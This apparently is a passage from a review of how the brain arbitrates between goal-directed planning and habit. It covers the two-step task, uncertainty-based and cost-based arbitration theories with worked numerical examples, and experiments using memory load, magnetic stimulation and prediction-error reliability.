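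People respond to whether an option's rewards are rising or falling, which a single running value does not capture. Suppose one option paid 40 points and then 60, while another paid 80 and then 60. A value learner that starts at 50 and corrects half of each error ends up with 52.5 for the first and 62.5 for the second, so it is more likely to stay with the second. People were more likely to stay with an option when its payment had just gone up, as it did for the first.

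Collins agrees with Eckstein and colleagues that a running value is a poor description of what people remember, but their accounts of memory differ. Working memory in Collins's account is small, whereas in the best model from Eckstein and colleagues, past rewards could affect choices for several dozen trials. That model also has a separate part that tracks actions without any information about their rewards, which allows for habits of the kind Miller and colleagues propose.

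These findings don't rule out cached values. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* reports one habit-like pattern that model-free learning explains best, and another that comes from planning a whole sequence of actions at once. Eckstein and colleagues studied a single-step game, which can't show what people do when they have to work out where a choice leads.

### Reading a low planning weight

When someone switches after a win that followed a rare transition but stays after a win that followed a common one, the transitions have affected her choice. The two-step task measures this effect well, and the effect is good evidence of planning if the design rules out the shortcuts that Akam and colleagues found. A low w is much harder to interpret, because w is the weight on planning relative to cached values. It falls if a person plans less, but also if she plans just as much and relies more on cached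 values. It can also fall because she misunderstands the game or chooses from memory of recent wins.

The effects of practice are another reason not to call the remainder habit. Habits should strengthen with repetition, but Daw and colleagues found no significant trend towards habit over their 201 trials. The volunteers who played without instructions showed the model-free effect from the start of the first session, before they could have formed much of a habit. 900 trials later, they were using the transitions more, whereas overtrained rats usually become more habitual.

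Even a devaluation test can't always distinguish habit from planning. Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023) argue in *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice* that a planner can also fail to respond when an outcome loses its value. So when a second task, brain stimulation or a change in reward lowers someone's w, she has probably made less use of what she knows about the game, but w doesn't show whether she fell back on habit or planned badly.

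## Arbitration by uncertainty

A planning weight describes how much planning contributes to someone's choices, but doesn't explain why. In 2005, Daw and colleagues proposed that, for each action, the brain relies on whichever system is likely to estimate the action's value more accurately. *Modeling choice and reaction time during arbitrary visuomotor learning*, a 2015 paper, credits them with the first account of how the two systems could together produce a single stream of behaviour.

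In this theory, both systems are rational and have the same aim, whereas some economists describe a rational system that contends with an impulsive or emotional one. The habitual and goal-directed systems each estimate Q(s,a), which here is the probability that taking action a in state s will eventually bring a reward the animal wants. They calculate this probability differently, so they make different errors.

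For each action, each system keeps a probability distribution over its possible values rather than a single number. The mean of the distribution is the system's best estimate, and the variance, the expected squared error of that estimate, measures its uncertainty. The arbitration rule is to use the mean from the system with the smaller variance.

The model uses the more certain estimate, even when it is the lower one. If the planner's estimate of the lever's value is 0.1 with a variance of 0.005, and the cache's is 0.9 with a variance of 0.008, the model uses 0.1. It applies this rule separately to each action in each state, so planning can control one action and habit another. It then picks an action at random, with higher-valued actions more likely to be picked.

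### Uncertainty and risk

In this theory, uncertainty means not knowing the odds, as distinct from risk, where the odds may be known but the result still depends on chance, as with the toss of a fair coin.

Suppose pressing a lever delivers a food pellet half the time. A rat that has pressed it twice and earned one pellet can't tell whether the rate is 40% or 60%. A rat that has pressed it 200 times and earned 100 pellets knows the rate is close to half. If both rats began by treating every rate as equally likely, the variance of their estimates is now 0.05 for the first rat and about 0.001 for the second. The next press is equally unpredictable for both, but arbitration depends on uncertainty about the rate, which is now much lower for the second rat. Random rewards therefore don't have to keep a rat planning forever.

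### Where each system's uncertainty comes from

Both systems start with no information and learn from limited experience. They also assume the world may change, so they gradually give old observations less weight. Because each system in effect learns only from recent experience, the variance of its estimates levels off above zero however long training lasts.

The planner uses that experience efficiently. Once it learns that the magazine holds food, it can update the value of every action that leads there. But in a large tree it has to skip some paths, so it may miss a reward or a danger. Daw and colleagues represent these inaccuracies as computational noise, which adds variance to the planner's value estimates at every step of search.

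The cache becomes accurate more slowly because it learns each value partly from other cached values, which may be wrong. But reading a stored value requires no search, so it adds almost no noise.

A planner with unlimited capacity would always be at least as accurate as the cache, so in this theory habits exist because real planners have limited capacity.

### A worked example

The variances below are illustrative and do not come from the paper's simulations. Early in training, the planner's variance for the lever is 0.012 and the cache's is 0.030. Late in training, the planner has a variance of 0.004 from limited data, plus 0.003 for each step of search, while the cache's variance has fallen to 0.008. The lever is two steps from food and the magazine is one.

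| Action | Planner's variance | Cache's variance | System in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever, early | 0.012 | 0.030 | Planning |
| Lever, late | 0.004 + 0.003 + 0.003 = 0.010 | 0.008 | Habit |
| Magazine, late | 0.004 + 0.003 = 0.007 | 0.008 | Planning |

If the rat learns to hate the pellets, it will keep pressing the lever, because the cached value is still high. But it will be less inclined to enter the magazine, because the planner's value for that action has dropped. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) write in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, a book chapter on the same theory, that animals do sometimes perform the first action of a sequence and leave out the second.

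Late in training, the planning and cache estimates for the lever are almost equally uncertain. Planning's variance of 0.010 means a typical error of about 10 percentage points in the estimated chance of reward, and the cache's variance of 0.008 means about 9. Yet the rule gives the cache complete control. Daw and colleagues mention a softer version that averages the two estimates and gives more weight to the more certain one. If each weight is proportional to 1 divided by the variance, planning would get 44% of the weight here, much like a planning weight of 0.44 in the two-step task.

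### Four findings from the animal experiments

Daw and colleagues simulated a rat that could press a lever or enter a magazine, and averaged the results over 250 runs. Both systems started with the same uncertainty. The planner's variance fell faster, so planning controlled the lever early in training and devaluation reduced pressing. With more training, the cache's estimate for the lever became less uncertain than the planner's, and devaluation no longer reduced pressing, which is known as the overtraining effect.

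The same simulation reproduced a difference between actions near the reward and actions further away. Planning kept control of magazine entry, the nearer action, throughout, because one step of search adds less noise than two. The evidence that real rats behave this way was weak and came from few reports. In the main experiment that Daw and colleagues cite, overtrained rats still entered the magazine less after devaluation, but the effect was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled the intact rats with two groups that had brain lesions.

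In another simulation, the rat could press a lever for one food or pull a chain for another, and planning kept control of both actions even after long training. The rat's experience was spread over more states and actions, so each value was based on fewer recent observations. In the worked example, halving the amount of data roughly doubles the variance that comes from limited data, from 0.004 to 0.008 for the planner and from 0.008 to 0.016 for the cache. The search noise for the distant action stays at 0.006, so the planner's total is 0.014, which is lower than the cache's 0.016.

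The theory also accounts for the effects of lesions. Each system can produce behaviour by itself, so if damage disables the cache, the planner takes over even where its variance would normally be too high for it to win control. Overtrained rats with dorsolateral lesions should then respond to devaluation, and they do. If damage disables the planner, even briefly trained actions should become insensitive to devaluation, as happens after prelimbic or dorsomedial lesions. These results are good evidence against theories that blend the two kinds of calculation in a single system, but they don't support the uncertainty rule in particular, because any theory with two separable systems predicts them.

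### Tasting the devalued food

The theory's riskiest prediction concerns a complication in the devaluation experiments. Some actions decline after devaluation only if the animal has tasted the food in its new state, for example while full, an experience researchers call incentive learning. In Balleine's experiments, rats immediately made fewer magazine entries after devaluation, but they pressed the lever less only once they had tasted the food again.

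According to the usual explanation, planning controls lever pressing throughout, but it keeps using the food's earlier, higher value until the rat eats some. Magazine entry changes at once because a third system controls it, the one that made Pavlov's dogs salivate when they expected food.

Daw and colleagues explain the same results without a third system. In their account, the planner's estimate of the food's worth drops immediately but also becomes less certain, because the rat has never eaten the food in this state. The cache's stored uncertainty doesn't change, although it should. Habit can therefore take over an action if the planner's estimate was previously only slightly more certain than the cache's.

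Suppose that after moderate training the planner's variance is 0.009 for the lever and 0.006 for the magazine, and the cache's is 0.012 for both. Planning controls both actions because its variances are lower. If devaluing the food without letting the rat taste it adds 0.005 to the planner's variances, they become 0.014 and 0.011, so habit now controls the lever and planning still controls the magazine. When the rat tastes the food, the extra uncertainty goes away and planning regains control of the lever.

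One experiment favours this account. Rats had to perform two learned actions in a row, a chain pull and a lever press. After the food was devalued, the action closer to it changed immediately, but the earlier one changed only after the rats had tasted the food. Neither action is an automatic reaction to food, which is what the third system was supposed to explain.

The two explanations make different predictions about rats whose habit system is disabled. If a rat has to taste the food for its planning system to learn the food's new value, disabling the habit system should make no difference. If it has to taste the food for control to shift from habit back to planning, a rat without a working habit system should immediately press less.

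### Other predictions

Daw and colleagues also predicted that each system goes on calculating its own preference when the other is in control, so recordings from its brain areas should show that preference. The animal's behaviour should match activity in the controlling system more closely, and longer training should shift the match from one set of areas to the other. Because dopamine responses to a cue reflect cached values, they should not change when the reward loses its value, though responses to the reward itself may.

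The structure of the task should also matter. Caching should have an advantage when one state can lead at random to any of several others, because a planner then has many branches to search. Planning should have the advantage when several states lead to the same one, because whatever the animal learns about the shared state applies to every action that leads there. Mentally demanding tasks should discourage planning, while unexpected changes should favour it because they make relevant data scarce.

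Nathaniel Daw later tested the prediction about change with Dylan Simon. In a world that never changes, model-free learning finds the best choices almost as quickly as planning does. Simon and Daw, in *Environmental statistics and the trade-off between model-based and TD learning in humans*, therefore looked for the planner's advantage in worlds that change. (TD, or temporal-difference learning, is a common form of model-free learning.)

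They considered an action that leads equally often to place A or place B, whose rewards differ by d. A planner tracks A and B separately and averages them. A model-free learner sees a single stream of rewards that jumps between the two, which adds d²/4 to the noise. More noise calls for a lower learning rate, and a learner with a low rate can't keep up with change. The best learning rate is

α = [ σ√(σ² + 4ε²) − σ² ] / 2ε²

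where σ² is the average squared change in the true reward from one trial to the next and ε² is the variance of the noise around it. If σ and ε are both 0.1 and d is 1, the best rate is 0.62 for the planner and only 0.18 for the model-free learner. Their expected squared errors are about 0.016 and 0.056. If ε rises to 0.5, the errors become 0.055 and 0.076, so the planner's advantage is smaller. Planning should therefore help most when rewards change quickly and noise is low.

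Simon and Daw then gave 55 people a game and analysed the 50 who varied their choices enough. Each person made 500 choices on a disc with four positions, where each action usually led to a particular neighbouring position and earned up to five coins. The game's speed of change and amount of noise varied from person to person. The researchers compared how strongly two past rewards influenced each choice. A model-free learner would use the reward that had actually followed the last visit, while a planner would use the latest reward at the position where the action usually led.

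Where rewards changed faster, the model-free influence was weaker (p = .00005) and the planning influence was no weaker. Where rewards were noisier, the planning influence was weaker (p = .035) and the model-free influence was about the same. These results fit the prediction, although faster change didn't reliably increase planning. They don't show that people compare variances, because, as Simon and Daw point out, people would behave the same way if planning took a fixed amount of effort and they used it only when it earned enough extra reward.

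### The noise behind the habits

Without computational noise, the model would never form habits. In the worked example, a planner with no search noise has a variance of 0.004 late in training, half that of the cache, so it would always control action. But Daw and colleagues assume this noise rather than deriving it from a working model of search. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, call it ad hoc, a single quantity representing limits on time, memory and energy.

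The results also depend on the size of the noise. With the other numbers in the example fixed, habit controls the lever only if each step adds more than 0.002, and planning keeps the magazine only if each step adds less than 0.004. The model is still constrained, because one noise level has to produce both of these results and the result with two foods. But nobody had measured the noise independently, and it is hard to see where it would come from in such a small task. Skipping paths makes sense in a tree with thousands of them, but a rat with a lever and a magazine has only a few to consider.

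Daw and colleagues themselves suggested that search might use energy or effort at each step instead of adding error. Or the planner might be built on the assumption that the world changes quickly, and the cache on the assumption that it changes slowly. The planner would then be more uncertain after long training even without any noise. The overtraining effect alone can't distinguish these explanations.

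### A qualitative fit

The simulations reproduce a pattern of yes-or-no results, and Daw and colleagues say they weren't aiming for a close numerical fit. Their simulated rat makes one choice at a time, whereas real rats press the lever whenever they like and experimenters measure how fast they press. Partly for this reason, the theory doesn't explain why interval schedules produce habits sooner than ratio schedules. Daw and colleagues concede that Dickinson's correlation account explains this better.

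The theory also doesn't easily explain Adams's finding that the same training produced habits when spread over ten days but not over two. Both groups had the same number of rewarded trials, so the simulated rat would behave the same way under either schedule. If old observations lose relevance as days pass, the ten-day group should have had less useful data and been more likely to plan, but that group formed habits.

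The theory also has a problem at the very start of learning, when the planner has hardly any data. Lengyel and Dayan (2007), in *Hippocampal Contributions to Control*, argue that a third system, based on memories of particular past events, should be useful then. An animal that has found food once may do better to repeat what it did than to plan with a poor model.

Experiments with two available actions could distinguish the theory from its rivals. Keramati and colleagues compared what three theories predict after long training, including their own, which weighs the benefit of planning against the time it takes.

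| Training | Dickinson | Daw and colleagues | Keramati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | Habit | Habit | Habit |
| Two actions, different foods of equal value | Planning | Planning | Planning |
| Two actions, same food | Habit | Either | Planning |
| Two actions, foods of very different value | Habit | Planning | Habit |

The first two rows match the animal data, so they can't distinguish between the theories. Keramati and colleagues knew of no tests of the other two. The last row is the most useful for testing the uncertainty theory. A rat that strongly prefers one food will soon choose it nearly every time, and under both rival theories this choice should become a habit. In Daw and colleagues' uncertainty theory, control doesn't depend on how far apart the values are, so the rat should keep planning.

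### The cost of finding out

To apply the rule, the brain has to know the variance of the planner's estimate. In the model, the same search produces both the estimate and its variance, so both systems must evaluate every action each time before their variances are compared. This means that even when the modeled rat acts from habit, it has already done all the planning and doesn't use the result.

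Arbitration of this kind can make choices more accurate, but it can't save effort. In a short conference abstract, *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and striatal systems for behavioural control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan note that deeper planning takes exponentially more time and becomes less accurate, but the arbitration rule accounts only for the loss of accuracy.

Keramati and colleagues cite evidence that animals plan less after practice. Rats often pause at a junction in a maze and look back and forth between the paths, as if considering each in turn, but they do this much less after long training. As people practise a new movement, brain activity shifts from the prefrontal cortex and caudate to motor areas and the putamen. If the planner searched as hard after practice as before, the pauses and prefrontal activity should not decline, and responses should not get faster.

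Despite this objection, the core idea could still hold if the brain had an easier way to estimate the planner's accuracy. It might track how wrong each system's recent predictions were, an idea that later researchers tested with brain scans. Daw and colleagues also suggested that the planner could compare uncertainties at each step and stop searching when a cached value was good enough. That would save effort, but before each step the brain would have to judge whether searching further was worthwhile.

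## Arbitration by cost

Other theories of arbitration are based on the effort that habits are supposed to save. They propose that an animal plans only when it expects the improvement in its choice to be worth the time and effort of planning. The driver at the second light has little to gain from working out a route she would have taken anyway, and if the light is green, stopping to think would delay her.

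The idea came from computer science. In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out a theory of rational metareasoning, which treats each step of thought as an action with a benefit and a cost. The value of a computation is how much it is expected to improve the choice, minus its cost. According to *Learning to select computations* (2017), an agent that follows the theory keeps computing until no computation has a positive value, then takes the action that looks best.

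Thinking longer improves a choice only if it changes the choice. Suppose someone playing the board game Othello has found a move worth 10, and a second move might be worth anything from 2 to 9. Although she is very unsure of the second move's value, studying it further won't help her choose, because even at its best it is worse than the first. Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, describes a program that ignores such moves. It won six of eight games against a standard search that looked six moves ahead, and examined about 76,000 positions compared with its opponent's 4.6 million.

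To calculate the exact value of a step of computation, one would have to account for all the later thinking it might lead to, which is usually too much to work out. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, instead valued each step as if it would be the last. They showed that this assumption fails in general, although their program still played well. For example, a chess player may have to check two replies before she can trust a sacrifice. If checking only one would never change her move, the one-step estimate gives each check no value, and she misses the sacrifice. *Selecting Computations* (2012) proves that the one-step rule never recommends more thought when the best possible rule would stop, though it may stop too soon.

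### The price of a second's thought

Keramati and colleagues applied this reasoning to habits. In their model, the cache stores an average value for each action and a spread, which is how far the true value might be from that average. Planning takes time, but they assume it reveals the action's true value exactly. The benefit of planning is therefore what the animal can expect to gain from learning that value before it chooses, which is called the value of perfect information.

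If A has the highest cached average and B the second highest, the gains are

Learning about B: true value of B − average of A, if B proves better than A

Learning about A: average of B − true value of A, if A proves worse than B

Otherwise the gain is 0, because the animal would have chosen A anyway. The model multiplies each possible gain by its probability, according to the cache, and adds up the results.

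The cost is the reward that the animal could have earned in the time it spends planning:

cost = R̄ × τ

R̄ is the average reward per second in recent experience, and τ is the number of seconds planning takes. The animal plans about an action if the value of perfect information is greater than R̄τ, the reward it would expect to miss while planning. Otherwise it uses the cached average.

Suppose an agent's habitual values are 6 for action A and 5 for action B, and A's value is certain. There is a 0.3 probability that planning would show B to be worth 8; otherwise, it would show B to be worth about 3.7. The agent would gain 2 by switching to B in the first case, and would stay with A and gain nothing in the second. The expected gain from planning is therefore 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Planning takes two seconds, and the agent has been earning 0.4 per second, so it would forgo 0.8 in reward while planning.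 Because this exceeds the expected gain, the agent acts on habit and chooses A.

| Situation | Expected gain | Cost of two seconds | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.6 | 0.8 | Habit |
| This choice pays double | 1.2 | 0.8 | Planning |
| Every choice pays double | 1.2 | 1.6 | Habit |
| Rewards elsewhere are half as frequent | 0.6 | 0.4 | Planning |

High stakes favour planning here only if they are unusual. If the reward for every choice doubles, the agent's time also becomes twice as valuable, so the agent plans no more often than before.

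### How practice leads to habit

Keramati and colleagues simulated a rat that could press a lever or go straight to the food magazine. At first, the cached values of the two actions were so uncertain that either action could have been better, so perfect information was very valuable. With practice, the value estimates became less uncertain and their averages moved apart. The rat was also earning more, so any delay lost it more reward.

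Simulated rats trained for either 40 or 240 trials before the food became harmful, with a reward of −1. Those trained for 40 were still planning, and they immediately lost their preference for the lever. Those trained for 240 had stopped planning after about 100 trials, and they kept pressing the lever.

The model also predicts that this habit will weaken during the extinction test. Because no food arrives, the average reward falls, so the rat gives up less by taking time to think. The cached values of the two actions also move closer together, which makes perfect information more valuable. An overtrained rat should therefore press quickly at first, then hesitate and respond to the devaluation. To test this, researchers would have to compare such rats with overtrained rats whose food had kept its value, since any rat presses less after a while without food.

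Planning takes time in this model, so the model also predicts reaction times, which the uncertainty theory does not. Keramati and colleagues compared these predictions with the results of an experiment by Pessiglione and colleagues, in which people learned by trial and error whether to touch a screen when they saw each of two pictures. People took longer to start moving while they were working out the rule than once they knew it, and slowed down again when the rule was reversed. The movement itself took the same time throughout, so they were probably not just moving hesitantly.

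The model also fits a much older finding that people take longer to respond when they have more options, but that after enough practice the number of options makes no difference. The fit isn't exact, because the model's thinking time rises linearly with the number of options, while unpractised people's reaction times rise logarithmically. A habit system could also produce slow early responses if choosing between similar cached values took longer. But people who have been told the rules respond correctly from the start, before they could have built up cached values.

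The model's weakest assumption is that planning gives perfect information. At the very start of learning, the cache has no information, so the model favors planning, but the planner may have no information either. Lengyel and Dayan identified much the same problem in the uncertainty theory. The model also fails to account for the effect of instructions. If someone tells an overtrained person that a coin has become worthless, her cache doesn't change. The arbitration rule uses only the cache and the average reward, so the model predicts that she will keep acting on habit, but most volunteers in the coin experiments adjusted as soon as they were told.

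### Other ways to count the cost

Pezzulo, Rigoli and Chersi (2013), in *The Mixed Instrumental Controller*, use a simpler estimate of what planning is worth:

value of information = C / (|Q(A) − Q(B)| + ε)

C is the uncertainty about the action, the term between the bars is the gap between the cached values, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The simulated rat imagines the action's results if the ratio exceeds a fixed threshold of 0.5, which represents both effort and delay. With an uncertainty of 1, it would do so if the cached values differed by 1, but not if they differed by 4.

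Planning doesn't replace the cached value in this model. The rat combines the two:

new value = (Q + C × sum of imagined results) / (1 + C × number of imagined results)

If the cached value is 2, the uncertainty is 1 and three imagined runs each give 5, the new value is (2 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 4 = 4.25. In a maze with one stable reward, the simulated rat gradually stopped imagining the paths. This matches recordings from real rats. At a junction, cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, become active as if the rat were already running down one of the paths, and this activity disappears as the route becomes a habit.

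The formula overestimates the value of information when two actions have almost the same cached value. Dividing by the small gap between them gives a huge result even if the uncertainty is small and a wrong choice would lose almost no reward. This effect is limited because the number of imagined runs also depends on the uncertainty. Keramati's measure doesn't have this problem, since the expected gain can't be large unless the true value might differ a lot from the cached one.

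Mental effort is the main cost in Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*. Their theory is about cognitive control, the processes that let someone pursue a goal despite distractions or a strong competing response. A standard example is the Stroop task, in which a person sees the word GREEN printed in red and has to name the colour of the ink. Reading the word is automatic, so naming the colour takes control. The theory gives each possible control signal a value:

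EVC = Σ P(outcome) × value of outcome − cost of the signal

A signal specifies what to control and how strongly, and its cost rises with its strength. The theory can therefore explain whether someone tries and how hard. In the invented example below, a correct answer earns 10 or 30 points, and a wrong answer earns nothing.

| Strength of control | Chance of a correct answer | Effort cost | EVC, 10 points | EVC, 30 points |
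|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Low | 0.80 | 1 | 7 | 23 |
| Medium | 0.90 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 24.5 |
| High | 0.93 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 23.4 |

Low control is best for 10 points and medium control for 30. High control isn't worth the effort in either case.

Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, apply this theory to habits. They suggest that people often keep responding for a slightly devalued reward because suppressing the response would take more effort than it is worth. If so, insensitivity to devaluation comes from the system that decides whether to restrain the habit and is not a fixed property of the habit. They predict that a more demanding test would make people start responding again even for a thoroughly devalued reward.

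The evidence from the brain is less encouraging. Shenhav and colleagues propose that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex chooses the control signal, so Eder and Dignath expected more activity there when a cue prompted people to work for a devalued reward. But activity in that region fell in the later imaging study in which one currency became worthless. Researchers also disagree about whether the region's activity reflects control. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* disputes an experiment that had favoured learning over control as the explanation for that activity.

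Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, propose that the brain learns the average reward from habit and from planning in a task, subtracts a cost for planning, and favours the system with the higher result. Suppose planning has averaged 6 points per trial and habit 5. With a cost of 1.5, planning comes to 4.5, so the brain relies on habit. If every reward doubled and the cost stayed the same, planning would come to 10.5 and habit to 10, so the brain would plan. In the model by Keramati and colleagues, doubling every reward doesn't change the choice, because the cost of time doubles too.

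| Theory | Benefit of planning | What counts as the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keramati and colleagues | Expected gain from knowing an action's true value | Reward missed while thinking |
| Pezzulo and colleagues | Uncertainty divided by the gap between actions | A fixed threshold for effort and delay |
| Shenhav and colleagues | Better expected outcomes | Effort, which rises with the strength of control |
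| Kool and colleagues | Extra reward that planning has earned in the task | A charge for lost time and other uses of attention |

Planning can have a cost in attention even when it has none in time. A person waiting for a bus loses no time by planning her evening, but she can't use the same attention to follow a conversation. Shenhav and colleagues cite experiments in which people accepted delays or gave up rewards to avoid mentally demanding tasks, choices that time alone can't explain. Keramati and colleagues accept that planning may have costs besides time, and suggest adding one for energy to their formula.

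### Deciding whether to think

Deciding whether to plan also takes thought, so the brain might have to decide whether that thought is worthwhile, and so on without end. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates the problem with the example of a person deciding how much to save for retirement. She could choose an amount at once, choose a method for deciding first, or start by thinking about how to choose the method, and so on.

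Deciding whether to plan or rely on habit could take more computation than it saves, which is a practical worry for theories of habit. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) notes that finding the best way to reason is generally at least as hard as the original problem. Kool and colleagues therefore object to theories in which the brain must calculate the value of information before each choice.

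Keramati and colleagues reply that their calculation is quick because the formula is short and the cache already holds the averages and spreads it needs. Updating those numbers takes a lot of computation, but the model does it after the animal has acted, so it doesn't delay the choice. This is a good answer if only time at the moment of choice matters. If effort or energy matters, the updating still counts, even though it happens later.

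The formula is also short partly because it treats the planner as perfect. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* points out that theories of this kind must either assume this or use an approximation, as Pezzulo and colleagues do. The paper's alternative needs no separate arbiter, because a single process weighs reward and information together.

Eder and Dignath argue that the expected value of control (EVC) avoids the regress because ordinary local computations in the brain can choose the control signal without a further controller. But the EVC formula combines the probabilities and values of future outcomes, much as a planner does, so calculating it afresh each time would require the kind of work the brain was supposed to avoid.

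Kool and colleagues propose the simplest way to end the regress. In their account, the brain uses a form of model-free learning to remember how well planning has worked before, rather than predicting whether it will help this time. Looking up a stored number requires no further decision. I expect such estimates to go wrong in the same way as any other cached value. For example, someone who has learned that planning is useless in a game may fail to plan when the rules change.

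Russell gives a more general answer in *Defining Intelligence* (2017). A real machine has finite speed and memory, so it can run only a finite number of programs. At least one of them must do as well as any other in the environments the machine will face, and that is the program to aim for. It might run a long computation in some situations and react at once in others, without ever computing why that is the best policy. This argument shows that a best compromise exists, but not how a brain would find it.

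Thorstad focuses more on what it is rational to do, and argues that an action should be judged separately from the thinking behind it. The driver may be right not to deliberate at every junction and still make a mistake by turning left without the medicine.

### Where cost and uncertainty part

Both kinds of theory predict that overtraining produces habits, that surprising changes bring planning back, and that a rat with two equally good foods keeps planning. They explain the last prediction differently. In the uncertainty theory, the rat keeps planning because it has little data about each action. In the model by Keramati and colleagues, it keeps planning because the two cached values stay so close that a small error could change the choice. That model therefore also predicts a habit if one food is much better.

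People plan more when a trial offers a larger reward, at least in a task where planning increases the reward they earn. This may not easily separate the theories, even though a larger reward doesn't make either system's predictions more accurate. Kool and colleagues argue that earlier cost theories can't directly explain the effect, because those theories also rely on the cache's uncertainty.

Whether that is right depends on how a signal of higher stakes changes the cached values. In the worked example, doubling both the values and their spread raised the expected gain from 0.6 to 1.2. But if only the averages double, A is worth 12 and B averages 10, with a 0.3 chance of being worth 13. The expected gain is then 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, which is below the original 0.6, so the agent has less reason to plan. Keramati's rule can therefore explain the effect only with an extra assumption about how the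 cache handles stakes.

A sharper test would change the planner's information without changing the cached values. Keramati and colleagues suggest giving a rat moderate training in a T-shaped maze, where it turns right to reach food near a window. Experimenters would then put the rat directly into that arm a few times, with the food missing or arriving at random. The planner's predictions about the arm would become less certain, but the cached value of turning right would stay the same because the rat hadn't made the turn again.

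Finally, the rat starts from the opposite end of the maze, where it has to turn left to reach the window. If greater uncertainty has made the planner less likely to take control, the rat should turn right out of habit. The cost model predicts that it will still head for the window, because the value of perfect information hasn't changed and, with food scarce lately, the rat gives up less by taking time to think. The experimenters would have to limit the number of empty visits, since a rat that had learned there was no food by the window would have a good reason to go the other way.

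## Experiments that shift the balance between planning and habit

If arbitration responds to circumstances, changing them should shift it. Since 2013, researchers have tried occupying people's attention, disrupting part of the brain, making events less predictable and raising the reward. Nearly all of these experiments use the two-step task or a variant of it. They measure planning by the weight w, or by how much a person's next choice depends on whether the last transition was common or rare.

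### A second task

Otto, Gershman and colleagues (2013), in *The Curse of Planning*, added a memory task to some trials of the two-step task. Two numbers appeared at the start of these trials, one higher in value and the other printed larger, such as a small 8 beside a large 3. Volunteers had to remember both while they made their choices. After they learned whether they had won, they had to say which side the higher or the larger number had been on. On these trials, they still tended to repeat choices that had been rewarded, but they showed almost no sign of planning.

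Both kinds of arbitration theory can explain this. With less memory available, planning produces more errors, so its estimates become less certain. Planning also takes attention away from the other task, which gives people a reason to plan less. A third explanation is that people may plan whenever they can, without weighing anything, and on these trials they couldn't. Kool and colleagues point out that such a rule wouldn't determine how people divide their attention among competing tasks. They also review evidence that people who do poorly on tests of mental control tend to plan less in the two-step task, which fits all three explanations.

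Practice can remove the effect. In *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training* (2015), Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues first repeated the experiment with 22 untrained people, whose w was 0.12 lower on average when they had to remember numbers. Another 23 people played the two-step task without the numbers for two days, 256 trials a day, then with them on the third day. Remembering numbers did not detectably lower their w. They answered 83% of the questions about the numbers correctly, about the same as the untrained group, so they weren't neglecting the numbers.

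This finding challenges the assumptions that practice turns planning into habit and that any behaviour that survives distraction must be habitual. Economides and colleagues suggest two explanations. The trained volunteers may have become efficient planners. They may also have worked out the consequences of each result at the end of the trial, after answering the number question, and stored the answer for next time. A third possibility is that they used one of the shortcuts Akam and colleagues described, in which a practised player follows a fixed rule that looks like planning.

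In the same study, the second task reduced planning, and it also made people use the latest reward less and choose more randomly. In an analysis that looked back over three trials, Economides and colleagues couldn't detect any model-free influence while people were remembering numbers, although that influence wasn't reliably lower than on ordinary trials. A distracted person may therefore plan less without relying more on cached values.

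### Magnetic stimulation

The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe, is important for working memory and mental control. In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) used bursts of magnetic pulses to make it less excitable for at least 20 minutes. On each of three days, 25 volunteers received the pulses over this region on the right or left, or over the top of the head as a control, and then played 201 trials of the two-step task.

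Volunteers planned less after stimulation on the right than after the control stimulation (p = .01). The model-free effect didn't change reliably (p = .20). Stimulation on the left had no overall effect, though people with a small working memory tended to plan less after it than people with a large one. The effects of right and left stimulation didn't differ reliably (p = .13), so the experiment doesn't show that planning depends specifically on the right side.

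This is good evidence that the region contributes to planning, but it provides little evidence of how the brain arbitrates between planning and habit. Smittenaar and colleagues suggest that the pulses damaged the planning system's predictions, which became less certain and lost influence. The pulses could equally have made planning more effortful or stopped it from working.

### Keeping track of recent errors

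Under the uncertainty theory, the brain has to run the whole planning calculation to know how much to trust it. *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning* (Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty, 2014) tested a rule that requires less computation. Under this rule, the brain judges each system by how wrong its recent predictions were, using errors that both systems already compute in order to learn.

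For the model-free system, the rule keeps a running average of the size of its reward prediction errors:

M ← M + η(|δ| − M)

δ is the latest error, the bars mean that its sign doesn't matter, and η sets how quickly old errors fade. If M is 0.4 and η is 0.25, an error of 0.8 raises M to 0.5, and an error of 0.1 on the next trial brings it back to 0.4. A low M means that the cached values have been reliable.

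A planner makes another kind of error, called a state prediction error, when an action leads somewhere unexpected. Its size is 1 minus the probability the planner had assigned to the state that appeared. Suppose an action leads to one place 90% of the time and to another 10% of the time, and the planner has learned these probabilities. Its error is 0.1 after the common result and 0.9 after the rare one, or 0.18 on average. If the two places are equally likely, the error is 0.5 every time. The full model estimates statistically how often these errors are close to zero, but there too, frequent surprises make the planner less reliable.

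The two reliabilities then pull the balance in opposite directions. In simplified form,

P ← P + a(1 − P) − bP

P is the weight on planning. The rate a rises when the model-free system has been making large errors, and b rises when the planner has. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, P settles at a/(a + b), or 0.67. If the world then becomes less predictable and b rises to 0.3, P drops to 0.53 after one trial and 0.47 after two, on its way to 0.4. Kool and colleagues note that the model keeps one reliability for each system, whereas Daw and colleagues calculated uncertainty for every action separately. They also note that it includes a constant bias towards the model-free system because planning takes effort. The model is therefore already partly a theory based on mental effort.

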